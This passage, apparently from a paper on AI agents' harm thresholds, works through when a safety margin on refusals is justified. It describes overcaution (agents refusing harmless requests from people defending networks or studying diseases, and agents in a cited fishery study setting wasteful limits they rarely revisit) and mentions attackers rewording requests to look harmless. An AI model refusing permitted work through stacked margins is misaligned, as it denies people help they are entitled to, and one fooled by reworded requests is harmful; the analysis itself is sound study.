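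The threshold rule uses the average harm that a harmful action does, so it already accounts for harms that are rare but enormous. If a harmful action usually does 9 points of harm but one in a thousand does 10,000, the average is about 19, and the limit falls from 10% to 5%. A developer who leaves out the rare case will set the limit too high, but one who includes it doesn't also need agents to stop short of the limit to allow for it.

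Uncertainty about *p* is a weaker reason for extra caution than it seems. An agent that thinks the chance of harm is equally likely to be 4% or 12% should act as if it were 8%. A safety margin helps when the estimates tend to be too low. Attackers can cause this by rewording their requests until they look harmless. If 15% of the requests that an agent rates at 8% are harmful, accepting 100 of them brings 85 points of benefit and 135 of harm. Refusing can also give the agent time to learn more, whereas some harm is permanent.

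Unreliable partners can justify extra giving, as the slight overpayments in the disaster game did by covering for a weak member. The right amount is limited, however. Suppose each agent that promises to pay into the fund that needs two givers actually does so 90% of the time. The expected totals are then:

| Agents that promise to give | Chance that the fund pays out | Expected group total |
|---|---|---|
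| 2 | 81% | 8.7 |
| 3 | 97% | 9.1 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 8.4 |

One spare giver is worth having, but a second one wastes more than it protects.

The reply to all these arguments is that a safety margin also harms people. Suppose a developer halves the 10% limit for safety when the risk estimates are sound. Of every 100 requests with an 8% chance of harm, the agent now refuses 92 harmless ones to stop eight harmful ones, giving up 92 points to avoid losing 72. The people refused may be defending a network or studying a disease, and records of safety incidents rarely include their losses. Yuan and colleagues make this point about biology, where refusing anything remotely related to a dangerous subject would block much legitimate teaching and research.

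Margins also compound when several agents each apply their own. Suppose ten agents need 40 fish a round from a lake that can supply 45. If the agent that measures the stock underreports it by 20%, the one that sets the quota takes off another 20%, and those that fish stay 20% below the quota, the group catches about 23 fish, 17 fewer than it needs, even though each agent was only moderately careful. Keeping a single margin in one place, where every agent can see it, would prevent this compounding.

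Agents in the fishery of Huang and colleagues made a similar mistake. When they could write enforceable limits, they often set them well below what the lake could sustain. Selfish groups with enforced limits lasted 8.3 months on average, compared with 6.2 without contracts, but their efficiency fell from 0.84 to 0.65. The caution helped them survive somewhat longer but reduced their total catch. The limits also stayed in place after they stopped being useful, because agents renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which their limit was clearly wasteful. If the limits had expired after a few rounds, the agents would have had to reconsider them.
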